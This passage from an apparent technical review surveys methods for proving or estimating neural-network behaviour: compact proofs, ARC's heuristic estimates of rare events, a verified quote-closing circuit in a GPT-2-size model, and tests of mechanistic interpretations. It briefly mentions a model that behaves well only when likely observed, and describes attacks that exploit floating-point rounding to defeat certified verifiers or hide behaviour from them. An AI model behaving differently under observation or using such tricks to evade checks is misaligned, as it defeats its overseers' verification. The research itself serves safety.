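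Yip and colleagues could calculate such a bound from the weights in time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs. They aimed only to show that the error is smaller than the typical size of the integral. The bound limits how far the layer can depart from the formula, and turning it into a bound on the network's accuracy would take further work. But it shows that many neurons can have a simple combined effect that a proof can use, so the proof need not assume the worst case for each neuron separately.

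Each of these networks has one layer and does one mathematical task. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, extending compact proofs to much larger models while keeping the bounds informative is an open problem.

### Replacing proofs with reasoned estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, does not expect this problem to be solved. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between the parts of a network, including those there is no reason to expect. Showing that no such interaction exists is often much harder than finding one.

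The digits of π illustrate the difficulty. Mathematicians expect about one digit in ten to be 0, because they know of no pattern that would favour any digit, but nobody has proved it. ARC wants to apply the same kind of reasoning to neural networks. In 2022, its researchers proposed treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revising the estimate. They call this a heuristic argument, or heuristic explanation.

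In the example of 1,000 small errors, a heuristic argument would put the total at about 3 instead of 100. If someone then found that half the errors always have the same sign, the estimate would have to increase. ARC tried this approach on the networks that find the largest number in a list. It followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the certified bounds were.

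Proof length can't measure understanding when there is no proof, so ARC proposed a replacement called surprise accounting. It adds how much the explanation assumes to how surprising the behaviour still is once the explanation is known, with both measured in bits. The first quantity corresponds to a proof's length and the second to the looseness of its bound.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106, for a total of 107. A fuller explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE and the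 OR gate always outputs TRUE. Describing the full pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but the method can also score explanations that are not proofs.

### Estimating behaviour without sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gave the programme the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. This would be most useful for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a disaster is 10^-18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the disaster would take about 10^18.

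ARC requires its estimates to come from the structure of the network, not from an assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If the network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, the estimator is allowed to count those outputs but not to treat the others as probably 1. The rule is meant to deal with a model that behaves well when it is likely to be observed but might not otherwise.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved the goal for networks with random weights. The method describes the whole range of inputs by their averages and spreads, then uses the weights to calculate how these change after each layer. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this average from 10,000 samples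 would typically give an error of about 0.006.

Real activity does not follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks higher-order cumulants, which describe how the activity departs from one. The first two orders of cumulants are averages and covariances. Tracking more orders takes more computation but gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version was less accurate than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a wider network should restore the advantage. Errors still build up with depth, but much more slowly than in a worst-case proof.

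The method also worked well on rare events. In one test, it estimated the probability that a four-layer network's final unit would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its typical error was less than 30%. With the same computation, sampling would usually have found no such event, and its estimates at those probabilities were less accurate than always guessing zero.

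Random weights are the easy case because they have no hidden structure to break the method's assumptions. Training creates structure, and the method has no comparable guarantee for trained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the method's estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

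### What an estimate gives up

A compact proof remains valid even if the interpretation behind it is wrong. A poor explanation pushes the bound towards 0%, so the failure is easy to see. A heuristic estimate lacks this protection, and can return a precise but badly wrong number if it treats dependent quantities as independent. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, accepts that such an estimator "could have terrible performance" if its assumptions fail.

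This matters most for a model whose parts work together to produce a rare harmful behaviour, because the presumption of independence would then fail for the behaviour the estimate is supposed to detect. ARC proposes to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms, because it might be hard to find in the finished weights. How to do this is still unclear. The same researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

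ARC has also given up on readable code. It expects its explanations to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and they could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand. In the version of the plan that relies on watching training, the estimator would not check whether an explanation is true. ARC would instead rely on a guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average over many training runs, which is weaker than a guarantee about the one model someone wants to use.

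In return, the estimates do not have to assume the worst case for every small unexplained effect, and they can give probabilities for events too rare to test for. For many engineering decisions, a good estimate of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would be more useful than a proof that the system works at least 70% of the time. The value of this approach depends on whether anyone can produce such estimates for trained models.

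Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says that nobody can yet predict a large network's accuracy by analysing how it works. His example in *Returning to ARC* is how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, which people can measure only by running the model. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but puts the odds that finding them is practical at less than even. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

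## Putting a verified program inside a language model

Nobody has proved a useful limit on how far a program extracted from a language model can differ from the model. An engineer can avoid part of this problem by putting the program into the model, so that it runs whenever the model does. In July 2026, the researcher Neel Somani described doing this in a model the size of GPT-2 small. His work is the most complete attempt so far to take one behaviour through every step from finding a circuit to proving something about it.

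In the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani argues that the field should aim to make models debuggable. Researchers would find the mechanism behind a fault, change it, and prove that the change preserves the desired behaviour on a declared domain. Somani does not expect a trained transformer to decompile into a single program.

Somani chose a simple behaviour. After text that contains an opening quotation mark, the model must choose between a closing double quote and a closing single quote. A variant uses types of bracket instead.

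### Four properties of a circuit

The proofs compare only the scores of the candidate answers, which here are the two closing quotes. Let C be the circuit, D the declared domain, and d(C, x) the candidate with the highest score on prompt x. P is a short reference program that returns the right answer. Somani proves four properties:

- Equivalence: `d(C, x) = P(x)` for every x in D.
- Invariance: `d(C, x) = d(C, x′)` for every listed pair of prompts that differ only in content that should not matter.
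- Edge necessity: for every edge e in the circuit, `d(C without e, x) ≠ d(C, x)` for at least one x in D.
- Robustness: for every x in D, no change of size ε or less to the circuit's final vector changes the answer.

Equivalence is the most important of the four properties. If the circuit always agrees with P, and P gives the same answer to both prompts in a pair, invariance follows. None of the four rules out another token, such as a comma, scoring higher than both quotes.

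Whether an edge counts as necessary depends on how the researcher removes it, and Somani does so by setting its signal to zero. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an Anthropic Fellows researcher's re-test of OpenAI's sparse circuits, reports that replacing removed signals with zeros usually gave much smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages. The circuit for choosing a pronoun had about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages. A circuit that is exact when everything else is set to zero may therefore be small partly because of the zeros.

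### Deriving the robustness radius

The last step of the model turns the final vector r into a score for each token t, equal to `w_t · r + b_t`. If y is the right answer and k the wrong one, the right answer's lead is

`m = (w_y − w_k) · r + (b_y − b_k)`

Adding a change δ to the vector changes the lead by `(w_y − w_k) · δ`. Suppose every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. The most damaging δ moves each entry by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the lead, so the lead falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_y − w_k. The answer therefore cannot change as long as ε is smaller than

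`ρ = m / (sum of absolute values of the entries of w_y − w_k)`

For example, if w_y − w_k is (3, −1) and the lead is 0.2, a change of up to ε in each entry lowers the lead by at most 4ε, so ρ is 0.2/4 = 0.05. If we measure δ by its Euclidean length instead, we divide by the Euclidean length of w_y − w_k. If there are several wrong answers, we compute ρ for each and take the smallest.

In Somani's final circuit, ε was 0.01 and the smallest radius for any prompt was 0.01515. These figures apply to changes in the vector just before scoring, not to changes in the prompt. Replacing a single word could move the vector much further.

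### Why normalisation had to go

The formula for ρ works only if the model computes the scores from the final vector using just a multiplication and an addition. An ordinary transformer also applies layer normalisation between the final vector and the scores.

Somani first worked with tiny models with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and wrote their circuits out in full as constraints for an SMT solver. This required replacing the exponentials in attention with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. Somani also replaced layer normalisation with a piecewise linear substitute that kept the vector's positive and negative entries within set limits. With these changes, Somani proved all four properties for a quote circuit and a bracket circuit.

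The substitute normalisation made robustness harder to prove. It switches from one linear formula to another at certain thresholds, and the verifier could certify a prompt only if no small change to the vector would cross a threshold. In one retrained model, exactly half of the inputs for each task were too close to a threshold, so the verifier returned "unknown" for them, although Somani found no change that altered a decision. A model without normalisation had no such thresholds, and the proof succeeded.

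The substitute also made larger models worse at predicting text. At GPT-2 size, the baseline had an average loss of 3.134 (lower is better). Sparsemax alone raised it to 3.197, and sparsemax with the new normalisation and a simpler neuron function raised it to 3.330. Removing layer normalisation after training, as in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni et al., 2025), raised the loss far less. When Somani did this to a model with sparsemax attention, the loss rose by 0.0087.

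### Circuits that missed one prompt

Somani originally planned to find a small circuit in the larger model and verify that circuit. Somani chose each circuit using a set of development prompts, then tested it once on fresh prompts. Somani never reused those prompts as a fresh test after seeing the result.

The plan failed by very small margins. Sparse circuits that had been right on every development prompt scored 247 out of 256, 255 out of 256, and 511 out of 512 on new prompts. Most circuit researchers would count 511 out of 512 as a success, but a single failure in the domain makes equivalence false, so it can't be proved.

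The method for choosing circuits may have made matters worse because it favored the circuit with the fewest edges, which tends to be one that only just works. Before the last round, Somani committed to a new rule that ranked circuits first by worst-case lead and then by fewest edges. The quote circuit still missed one prompt. The bracket circuit was right on every prompt, but only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the extraction had not simplified the attention. Hadad and colleagues' certified digit circuits similarly grew to nearly the whole network when the input region became larger.

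### Replacing a head's attention with code

Somani then stopped looking for a circuit that was simple enough to verify and built one, in five steps:

1. Remove layer normalisation from the trained model. Over 5,000 steps of further training, Somani gradually replaced the varying divisors with constants, which ranged from about 0.03 in early layers to 0.30 near the output.
2. Replace the attention patterns of two heads with short programs.
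3. Freeze every other weight in the model, and publish a hash of each one, a digital fingerprint that would change if the weight did.
4. Calibrate the program heads by training only the two matrices that determine what they copy and where they put it.
5. Extract a circuit from the modified model and verify it.

The programs come from a small language that can test which token is at a position, where it is, and how far away it is, and can combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". A rule for finding an opening quote could be as short as this:

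```python
def attends(tokens, i, j):
    return j < i and tokens[j] in OPENING_QUOTES
```

In an ordinary attention head, the attention weights A_ij and the vectors x_j that they multiply both depend on the earlier layers, and products of two unknowns are very hard for a solver to handle. A program head computes A_ij directly from the text, so for any given prompt the weights are fixed numbers and the output is linear in the vectors.

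Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads with code, but judged each program by how much of the attention pattern it reproduced. In the small models, Somani accepted a program only if the model's choice between the candidate answers stayed the same on every prompt. Somani used overlap with the original pattern only as a diagnostic, because different patterns can lead to the same decision.

The final circuit has three edges:

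`embedding → first MLP layer → program head → scores`

Gao and colleagues found a circuit of the same overall shape for closing strings in their weight-sparse model.

### Sixty-seven seconds of arithmetic

The declared domain is all 1,280 development and test prompts from the last round of the failed search. Somani used all of them to build the circuit, so none are left as fresh tests. Somani makes no claim about prompts outside this domain.

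The verifier first converts the weights to exact fractions. For each prompt, the program determines the attention weights. Each neuron in the MLP layer applies one of two linear formulas, and the verifier picks the formula by checking whether the neuron's input is positive or negative. Everything else is multiplication and addition. Preparing the circuit took 16 seconds, and the 1,280 prompts took 51 seconds.

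The circuit agreed with the reference program on all 1,280 prompts and met the invariance and robustness conditions everywhere. Removing any one of the three edges changed exactly half of the decisions (640), as we would expect from a single chain. Cutting the chain anywhere stops the signal, so the circuit gives the same answer for both types of quote and is wrong for one of them.

The prompt, the program and the weights were all fixed, so the solver had no unknown values to search for, and its final comparisons took no measurable time. To check the calculation, Somani ran eight prompts through a slower version that keeps every intermediate value as an unknown, and got the same results.

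### Another route to the same answer

Somani also switched off both program heads to test how much the full model relies on them. The model made the same decision in 1,256 of 1,280 cases (98%), so the rest of the network can usually choose the right quote without them.

So the model hardly needs the circuit, even though every edge is necessary within it. If an engineer rewrote the program to choose double quotes every time, the model might still close single quotes correctly. Somani's essay suggests that if a model can bypass a verified circuit, a formal search will find an example. Here the solver could not have found the bypass, because Somani gave it only the circuit. Switching off the heads in the full model revealed the bypass.

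*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar redundancy in ordinary models. Removing one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect, which partly made up for the loss. This is surprising because a model in normal use never loses a layer.

For GPT-2's name task, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two circuits that choose the right name every time. Each has more than 1,100 edges, but they share only 96. The same researchers found a circuit for the task with only three edges, and for each of those edges they could find another good circuit without it. Somani's result fits this pattern.

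### Why the calibration could not add a bypass

In the small models, Somani at first trained the rest of the network after installing the program heads, but the network sometimes learned to do the task without them, which made the program pointless. Training that also switched off individual heads could move the mechanism to a different head. Switching off heads both singly and together during training eventually worked, but Somani sometimes had to extract the circuit again and repeat the process when a new path appeared.

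Freezing the other weights rules this out by a short argument. Call the frozen weights θ and the trainable weights inside the program heads φ. When the program heads are off, φ has no effect on the output, so

`M(x; θ, φ before, heads off) = M(x; θ, φ after, heads off)`

This holds for every possible prompt, not just the 1,280. Any decision the model can make without the program heads, it could already make before calibration. The alternative route behind the 1,256 decisions must therefore have existed before calibration. Anyone with the published hashes can check that θ did not change.

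The argument rules out new bypasses but not existing ones. Freezing also limits which behaviours the method can handle, because calibration cannot gather a computation that is spread across the whole network, as the bracket task seems to be. For such cases, Somani suggests training that moves the behaviour into a program while keeping some similar check on the rest of the model. How to do that is an open question.

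### What listing the prompts would have shown

With only 1,280 prompts in the domain, anyone could run the circuit on all of them. That would have settled most of what Somani proved:

| Claim | Status | Would running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts show it? |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with the reference program | Proved | Yes |
| It gives the same answer to both prompts in each pair | Proved | Yes |
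| Removing any edge changes some decisions | Proved | Yes, after repeating the run without each edge |
| No change of up to 0.01 in the final vector alters a decision | Proved | No, because there are infinitely many possible changes |
| Calibration added no bypass outside the program heads | Proved by argument | No, because it applies to all prompts |
| The full model keeps 1,256 decisions without the program heads | Measured | No, this needs a run of the full model |
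| Removing normalisation raised the loss by 0.0087 | Measured | No, this needs ordinary text |
| The circuit works on other prompts | Not claimed | No |

For the first three claims, an ordinary run has an advantage over the proof because it tests the software that people would use. The proof concerns an idealised circuit that calculates with exact fractions, while the real one rounds. The robustness result partly addresses this difference, because rounding cannot change the answer if it shifts the final vector by less than the radius. Rounding errors are normally much smaller than 0.015, but Somani did not prove a limit on them.

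Somani acknowledges that comparing two functions on a short list of inputs doesn't require a solver. A solver is useful for checking claims about continuous ranges, and it lets researchers state different kinds of claims in one language. But on the GPT-2-size circuit, even the robustness proof requires only one division per prompt for each wrong answer.

The circuit's design may allow a much broader proof. The MLP layer works on each position separately, and the program head copies only from the positions its program selects. If the head selects only the opening quote, the scores depend only on that token and its position. Checking each kind of opening quote at each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions would then cover every prompt on which the program finds the right quote. A separate proof about the program could identify those prompts.

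### Training a model towards a simpler circuit

A different experiment supports Somani's conclusion that researchers may have to build the object they verify. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained language models so that a chosen behaviour ran through fewer connections. In each round, the procedure estimates how much every connection matters and cuts the least important 30%. It then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to make the reduced circuit's output match the original model's. If accuracy or general language performance falls too far, it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

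Senthil Kumar tried this on four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the one the best standard method found without retraining, by a factor of about 8 on average. Without retraining, the same search found circuits about 7 times larger. So most of the gain came from changing the model, as it did for Somani, rather than from a better search.

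Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, which was few enough to check every subset. In 11 of them, no smaller subset of the edges still performed the task well enough. The check measured accuracy on a set of test prompts, with a tolerance of five percentage points, so the result is much weaker than equivalence on every prompt in a domain.

The retrained circuits choose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and the retraining raised perplexity on unrelated text by a median of 9%. The adapter can change computation in many parts of the model, so the argument that rules out new bypasses in Somani's calibration does not apply here. Senthil Kumar tries to limit the problem by training the circuit to match all of the original model's output probabilities instead of only the right answers, but this does not constrain how the model computes them.

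Another option is to train a model to imitate a program. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, wrote three programs in RASP and compiled them into small transformers with Tracr. They then trained GPT-2-large so that a linear map could recover the compiled model's variables from GPT-2-large's residual stream at each layer. The trained model scored 99.9% on checking brackets, 99.2% on counting characters and 95.0% on addition.

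The model's accuracy varied widely on inputs outside the range of its training data. With inputs three times as long, it was 98.5% for brackets but 2.8% for counting, and for sums of four-digit numbers it was 0.9%. The compiled programs could not handle some of these tests either, but Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model stops representing the program's variables on very unfamiliar inputs. In Somani's program heads, the code runs as written, so the attention rule stays the same on unfamiliar inputs. The weights that process what the head copies are still learned, and nobody has tested them beyond the 1,280 prompts.

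### Verifying a stand-in for the circuit

Some circuits are too complicated to write out as constraints, and their owners may not want to modify the model. For these, Somani uses a weaker method called *Symbolic Circuit Distillation*, announced in January 2026. It works on a copy of the circuit's behaviour and leaves the circuit unchanged.

A person supplies a circuit and a small domain, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a short list. Somani trains a small network, the surrogate, to reproduce the circuit's answer on every input in the domain. Somani then searches through simple Python programs built from counters, on-off switches and thresholds. An SMT solver looks for an input on which the program and the surrogate give different answers.

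Somani applied this to two of OpenAI's sparse circuits. For the bracket circuit, the search found a short program and the solver proved that it matched the surrogate throughout the domain. For the quote circuit, the best program matched every example in the data used to find it, but the solver returned this counterexample:

`[!, ", !]`

The program output a closing double quote where the circuit output a single one. The double quote looks correct, since the only quotation mark in the input is double, but the program was supposed to match the circuit, even when the circuit's answer was odd. The failed proof exposed a quirk in the circuit that had not shown up in the ordinary examples.

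The search covered only one family of programs, so the counterexample does not rule out a short description of the circuit. Several simple rules could explain the circuit's behaviour on ordinary text, such as following the first quote, following the last quote, or checking whether the number of quotes is odd or even. Determining which rule the circuit follows requires inputs on which the rules give different outputs, and a solver can find these automatically.

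A proof about a surrogate applies to the circuit only if the two agree on the whole domain. Somani can establish this for a small domain by running both on every input, but it would be simpler to skip the surrogate and compare the program with the circuit directly on every input. On a domain too large to list, the surrogate could make a proof possible where the circuit itself is too complicated for the solver. Somani could then check the surrogate against the circuit only on samples, and the proof would be no more reliable than the match between them.

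## What a verified part leaves unproved about the whole model

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) contains the most complete formal proof about a circuit that a language model uses to close quotation marks. It proves only that a three-edge circuit in a modified model ranks the right closing quote above the wrong one on 1,280 listed prompts. It does not prove that the whole model always closes quotations correctly.

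*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that existing formal methods certify the behaviour of either a whole model or a circuit, and work only on small models. A reader therefore needs to know which of the two a proof covers and under what assumptions.

### Where the assumptions enter

Each of the four steps from a network to a proof adds at least one assumption, and using the result adds another:

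| Step | Assumption | In Somani's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the activity in features | Unexplained remainder: whatever the features miss does not matter | Not needed, because the circuit uses the model's own parts |
| Extract a circuit | Unexplained remainder: the dropped parts do not matter | Everything outside the circuit is zero |
| Write the circuit as a program | Output projection: only certain outputs count | Only the two closing quotes count |
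| | Number format: idealised arithmetic matches the computer's | Exact fractions replace rounded numbers |
| Prove a property | Domain: the listed inputs are the ones of interest | 1,280 prompts |
| Use the result | Surrounding system: other software behaves as expected | The software that exports and runs the model works correctly |

How much of the model remains unproved varies widely. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a proof based on such a graph could leave out most of what the model does.

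The output projection is easy to overlook. It scores every token in the vocabulary, so a circuit can correctly score a double quote above a single one while the model outputs a comma.

The domain can also be smaller than it looks. Somani's first set of 128 test prompts contained only 16 different prompts, each repeated eight times. Somani replaced the set and later published a three-token input, outside the final domain, for which the solver had found a counterexample.

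### Illustration: 1,280 tests without a failure

A proof about 1,280 listed prompts guarantees nothing about any other prompt. Testing a random sample of the same size provides some evidence about other prompts, and we can calculate how much.

Suppose someone draws 1,280 prompts at random from the text a model receives in use, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1280. This chance falls to 5% when

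`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1280) ≈ 0.0023`

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.23%. A model that answers a million prompts a day could still fail on about 2,300 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The result applies only to prompts drawn the same way. It doesn't cover a new group of users or an attacker who searches for prompts that fail. It also doesn't apply to Somani's 1,280 prompts, because Somani used them to build the circuit. Repeated prompts don't count as extra tests. With no failures in 128 random prompts, the limit on the failure rate would be 2.3%; with 16 prompts, it would be 17%.

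### When correct parts make a correct whole

Suppose a network runs in several steps, and a program has a matching step for each one. We also need a translation, α, that converts the network's activity after each step into the program's variables. The program's step i is correct if

`α_i(N_i(s)) = P_i(α_(i−1)(s))`

for every state s that the network can reach before that step. Here N_i is the network's step and P_i is the program's. In other words, running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the program.

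If every step produces exactly the right variables whenever it starts from the right ones, the whole program is correct. The first step gives the second the right variables to start from, and so on to the output. The argument fails if a step is only approximately right, or if its check doesn't cover every state the earlier steps can produce.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a set of tests. The paper takes the idea from abstract interpretation, which analyses software by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions. For example, an analyser that records only the signs of numbers can still determine that the product of two negative numbers is positive.

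Palumbo and colleagues also use a second translation, γ, which converts the program's variables back into network activity. They set out four conditions, which they call axioms, for every step:

- Prefix equivalence: after running from the input up to this step, the program has the same variables as the translated network.
- Component equivalence: if the program receives the network's translated state just before this step, it produces the right variables just after it.
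- Prefix replaceability: if the program runs everything up to this step and the network does the rest, the final output stays the same.
- Component replaceability: if the program runs only this step and the network does everything else, the final output stays the same.

Each condition may fail on a share ε of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from a random sample and report an upper limit on it with 95% confidence, so their results are statistical evidence rather than proof.

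The component tests cannot replace the prefix tests, because errors can accumulate. If each step computes the wrong variables on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the program may be wrong on up to a fraction i · ε after i steps. With ε at 1%, this bound reaches 100% after 100 steps and is then useless. For the two replaceability conditions, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound only under strong assumptions, including that every step of the network can be reversed.

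### Illustration: 144 parts that each match 99% of the time

The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads. Suppose someone writes a program for each head, and each program matches its head on 99% of inputs. If the mismatches are independent, the share of inputs on which all 144 match is

`0.99^144 ≈ 0.235`

On more than three-quarters of inputs, at least one program would be wrong. For all 144 to match on 99% of inputs, each would have to match on about 99.993%.

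The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. If they all failed on the same inputs, they would all match on 99% of inputs. If their failures overlapped as little as possible, there might be no input on which they all matched. The calculation also counts some mismatches that would not change the model's answer.

### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tested their axioms on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. Each input is a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)", and the network must predict whether some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible choices. The network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

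The extracted program has three steps:

```python
def satisfiable(formula):
    clauses = [(formula[4*i + 1], formula[4*i + 2])
               for i in range(10)]
    checks = [check(clauses) for check in neuron_checks]
    return any(checks)
```

The first layer stores each clause at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments of true and false to the variables. For example, one neuron is active if the formula is true when x0 is true and the other variables are false. A strong response from any of these neurons makes the network output "satisfiable".

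The table shows the upper limits on how often each condition failed:

| Step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Check the choices | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Combine the checks | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The program read the clauses correctly in every test formula. But replacing the first layer with this step changed the network's answer about 4% of the time, so something in the layer's activity besides the clauses affects the answer.

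The program predicts the final answer much more accurately than it describes the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues also tried simpler rules, which list the choices that activate each neuron and leave out any exceptions. These rules were wrong about at least one neuron for up to 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the rules in the table. But they predicted the final answer better, with an error of at most 0.3% instead of 1.3%. Comparing only the outputs would therefore favor the less accurate description of the network.

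To see how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues replaced each clause from the first step with a random one 1% of the time. The first step's error was then about 9.5%, but the component test results for the later steps did not change, because those tests start from the network's own state. The prefix tests detected the damage, and the limit on errors in the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Adding the errors of the three steps would have given a limit of about 28%. The actual error was much lower because the last step needs only one successful check, so many mistakes in the other checks make no difference.

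### How the translation can hide errors

The results also depend on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but when they translate back into network activity, they set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changed the network's answer for up to 24.9% of formulas instead of 1.3%.

A sufficiently flexible translation between a network's activations and an explanation's variables can make almost any explanation look right. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly if the translation is unrestricted. In experiments, even networks with random weights matched almost perfectly, because the translation was performing the computation that the explanation attributed to the network. Allowing only simple translations, such as linear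 maps, reduces this risk but may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way.

Testing one part at a time can also miss errors when a network has duplicate parts. Palumbo and colleagues describe a case in which two parts carry the same information and the program describes both wrongly. Replacing either part leaves the output unchanged because the other still supplies the information. Replacing both would expose the mistake, but a model with 144 heads has about 2 × 10^43 combinations of heads to try.

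### Why one circuit cannot prove that a model never does something

Duplicate circuits matter most for claims that a model never does something. To prove such a claim, researchers have to check every path that could produce the behaviour, including any outside the circuit they have found.

Suppose a model must never output a certain word. In a model without a final normalisation step, the word's lead over a permitted alternative is a sum:

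`lead = contribution of the circuit + contribution of everything else`

Suppose a proof shows that the circuit always contributes −4 or less. The forbidden word is certain to lose only if the rest of the model contributes less than 4 on every input. Even if the rest of the model never contributed more than 1 in a test, it could still contribute 4 or more on untested inputs, so this limit needs its own proof.

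Proving that a circuit favours the right answer does not prove that the full model will choose it, because the rest of the model also contributes to each answer's score. If the circuit favours the right answer over a wrong one by 2, but the rest of the model favours the wrong one by 3, the full model will score the wrong answer higher. Somani therefore also ran the full model on the 1,280 prompts. It chose the right quote every time, but rarely needed the program heads to do so.

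Researchers can search for other paths, but an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that none exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how differently a circuit and the full model respond to the same ablation, so a lower score is better. GPT-2's main name circuit scored 0.47 without its backup heads and 0.24 with the backups that the method found, so some of the difference remained.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed a circuit for whether something is alive from each of four models and repeated their search, but found no effective replacement in any of them. They acknowledge that a backup could still exist if it is spread over many connections or appears only with different data or a different measure of success.

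Models that reason in writing may have even more paths to cover. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarizes earlier research as showing that several pathways can produce the answer at once in these models, each using a different part of the text.

Gross and colleagues avoid this problem in their accuracy proofs by assuming the worst case for every unexplained part, but the resulting bounds are much weaker for larger networks.

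### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat numbers as exact, but computers store them in floating-point formats with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets 0 for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 but 1 for 2^24 − 2^24 + 1.

Rounding can break properties that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to their neurons. SoftSign's output never falls when its input rises in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit floating point.

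Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could use this gap. They studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. A verifier had certified that no small change to certain images could alter the network's answer. Their attack had three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until the verifier can only just certify it.
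2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding pushes the network over the boundary.

The attack was tested with 64 images on each of five standard ways of running the networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an image that the verifier had ruled out. It worked at least once on each of the five, and most often on a fast method with larger rounding errors, where it worked in half the cases.

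Jia and Rinard warn that allowing for rounding error by verifying a slightly larger range than necessary, such as changes of up to 0.1 when the claim covers only 0.09999, guarantees nothing without a proven limit on that error. They note that an attacker who controls the weights can make the error much larger.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built networks whose behaviour depends on how the computer does the arithmetic. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers but 0.11% with 32-bit numbers, using the same weights. Another, run on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in groups of ten, because the group size changed the order of the additions. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested missed at least two of the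 four kinds of hidden behaviour.

### A proof that allows for rounding

A remedy now exists for small networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, started with a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic. The certifier certifies an image if the right answer's lead is greater than L · ε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the image and L limits how fast the lead can change.

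Murray added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect afterwards. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large values cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy hardly changed, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found that at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same kind of search found no false certificates for test images on the unaltered networks, so the danger comes mainly from someone who can tamper with the weights.

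Murray's new check requires a larger lead:

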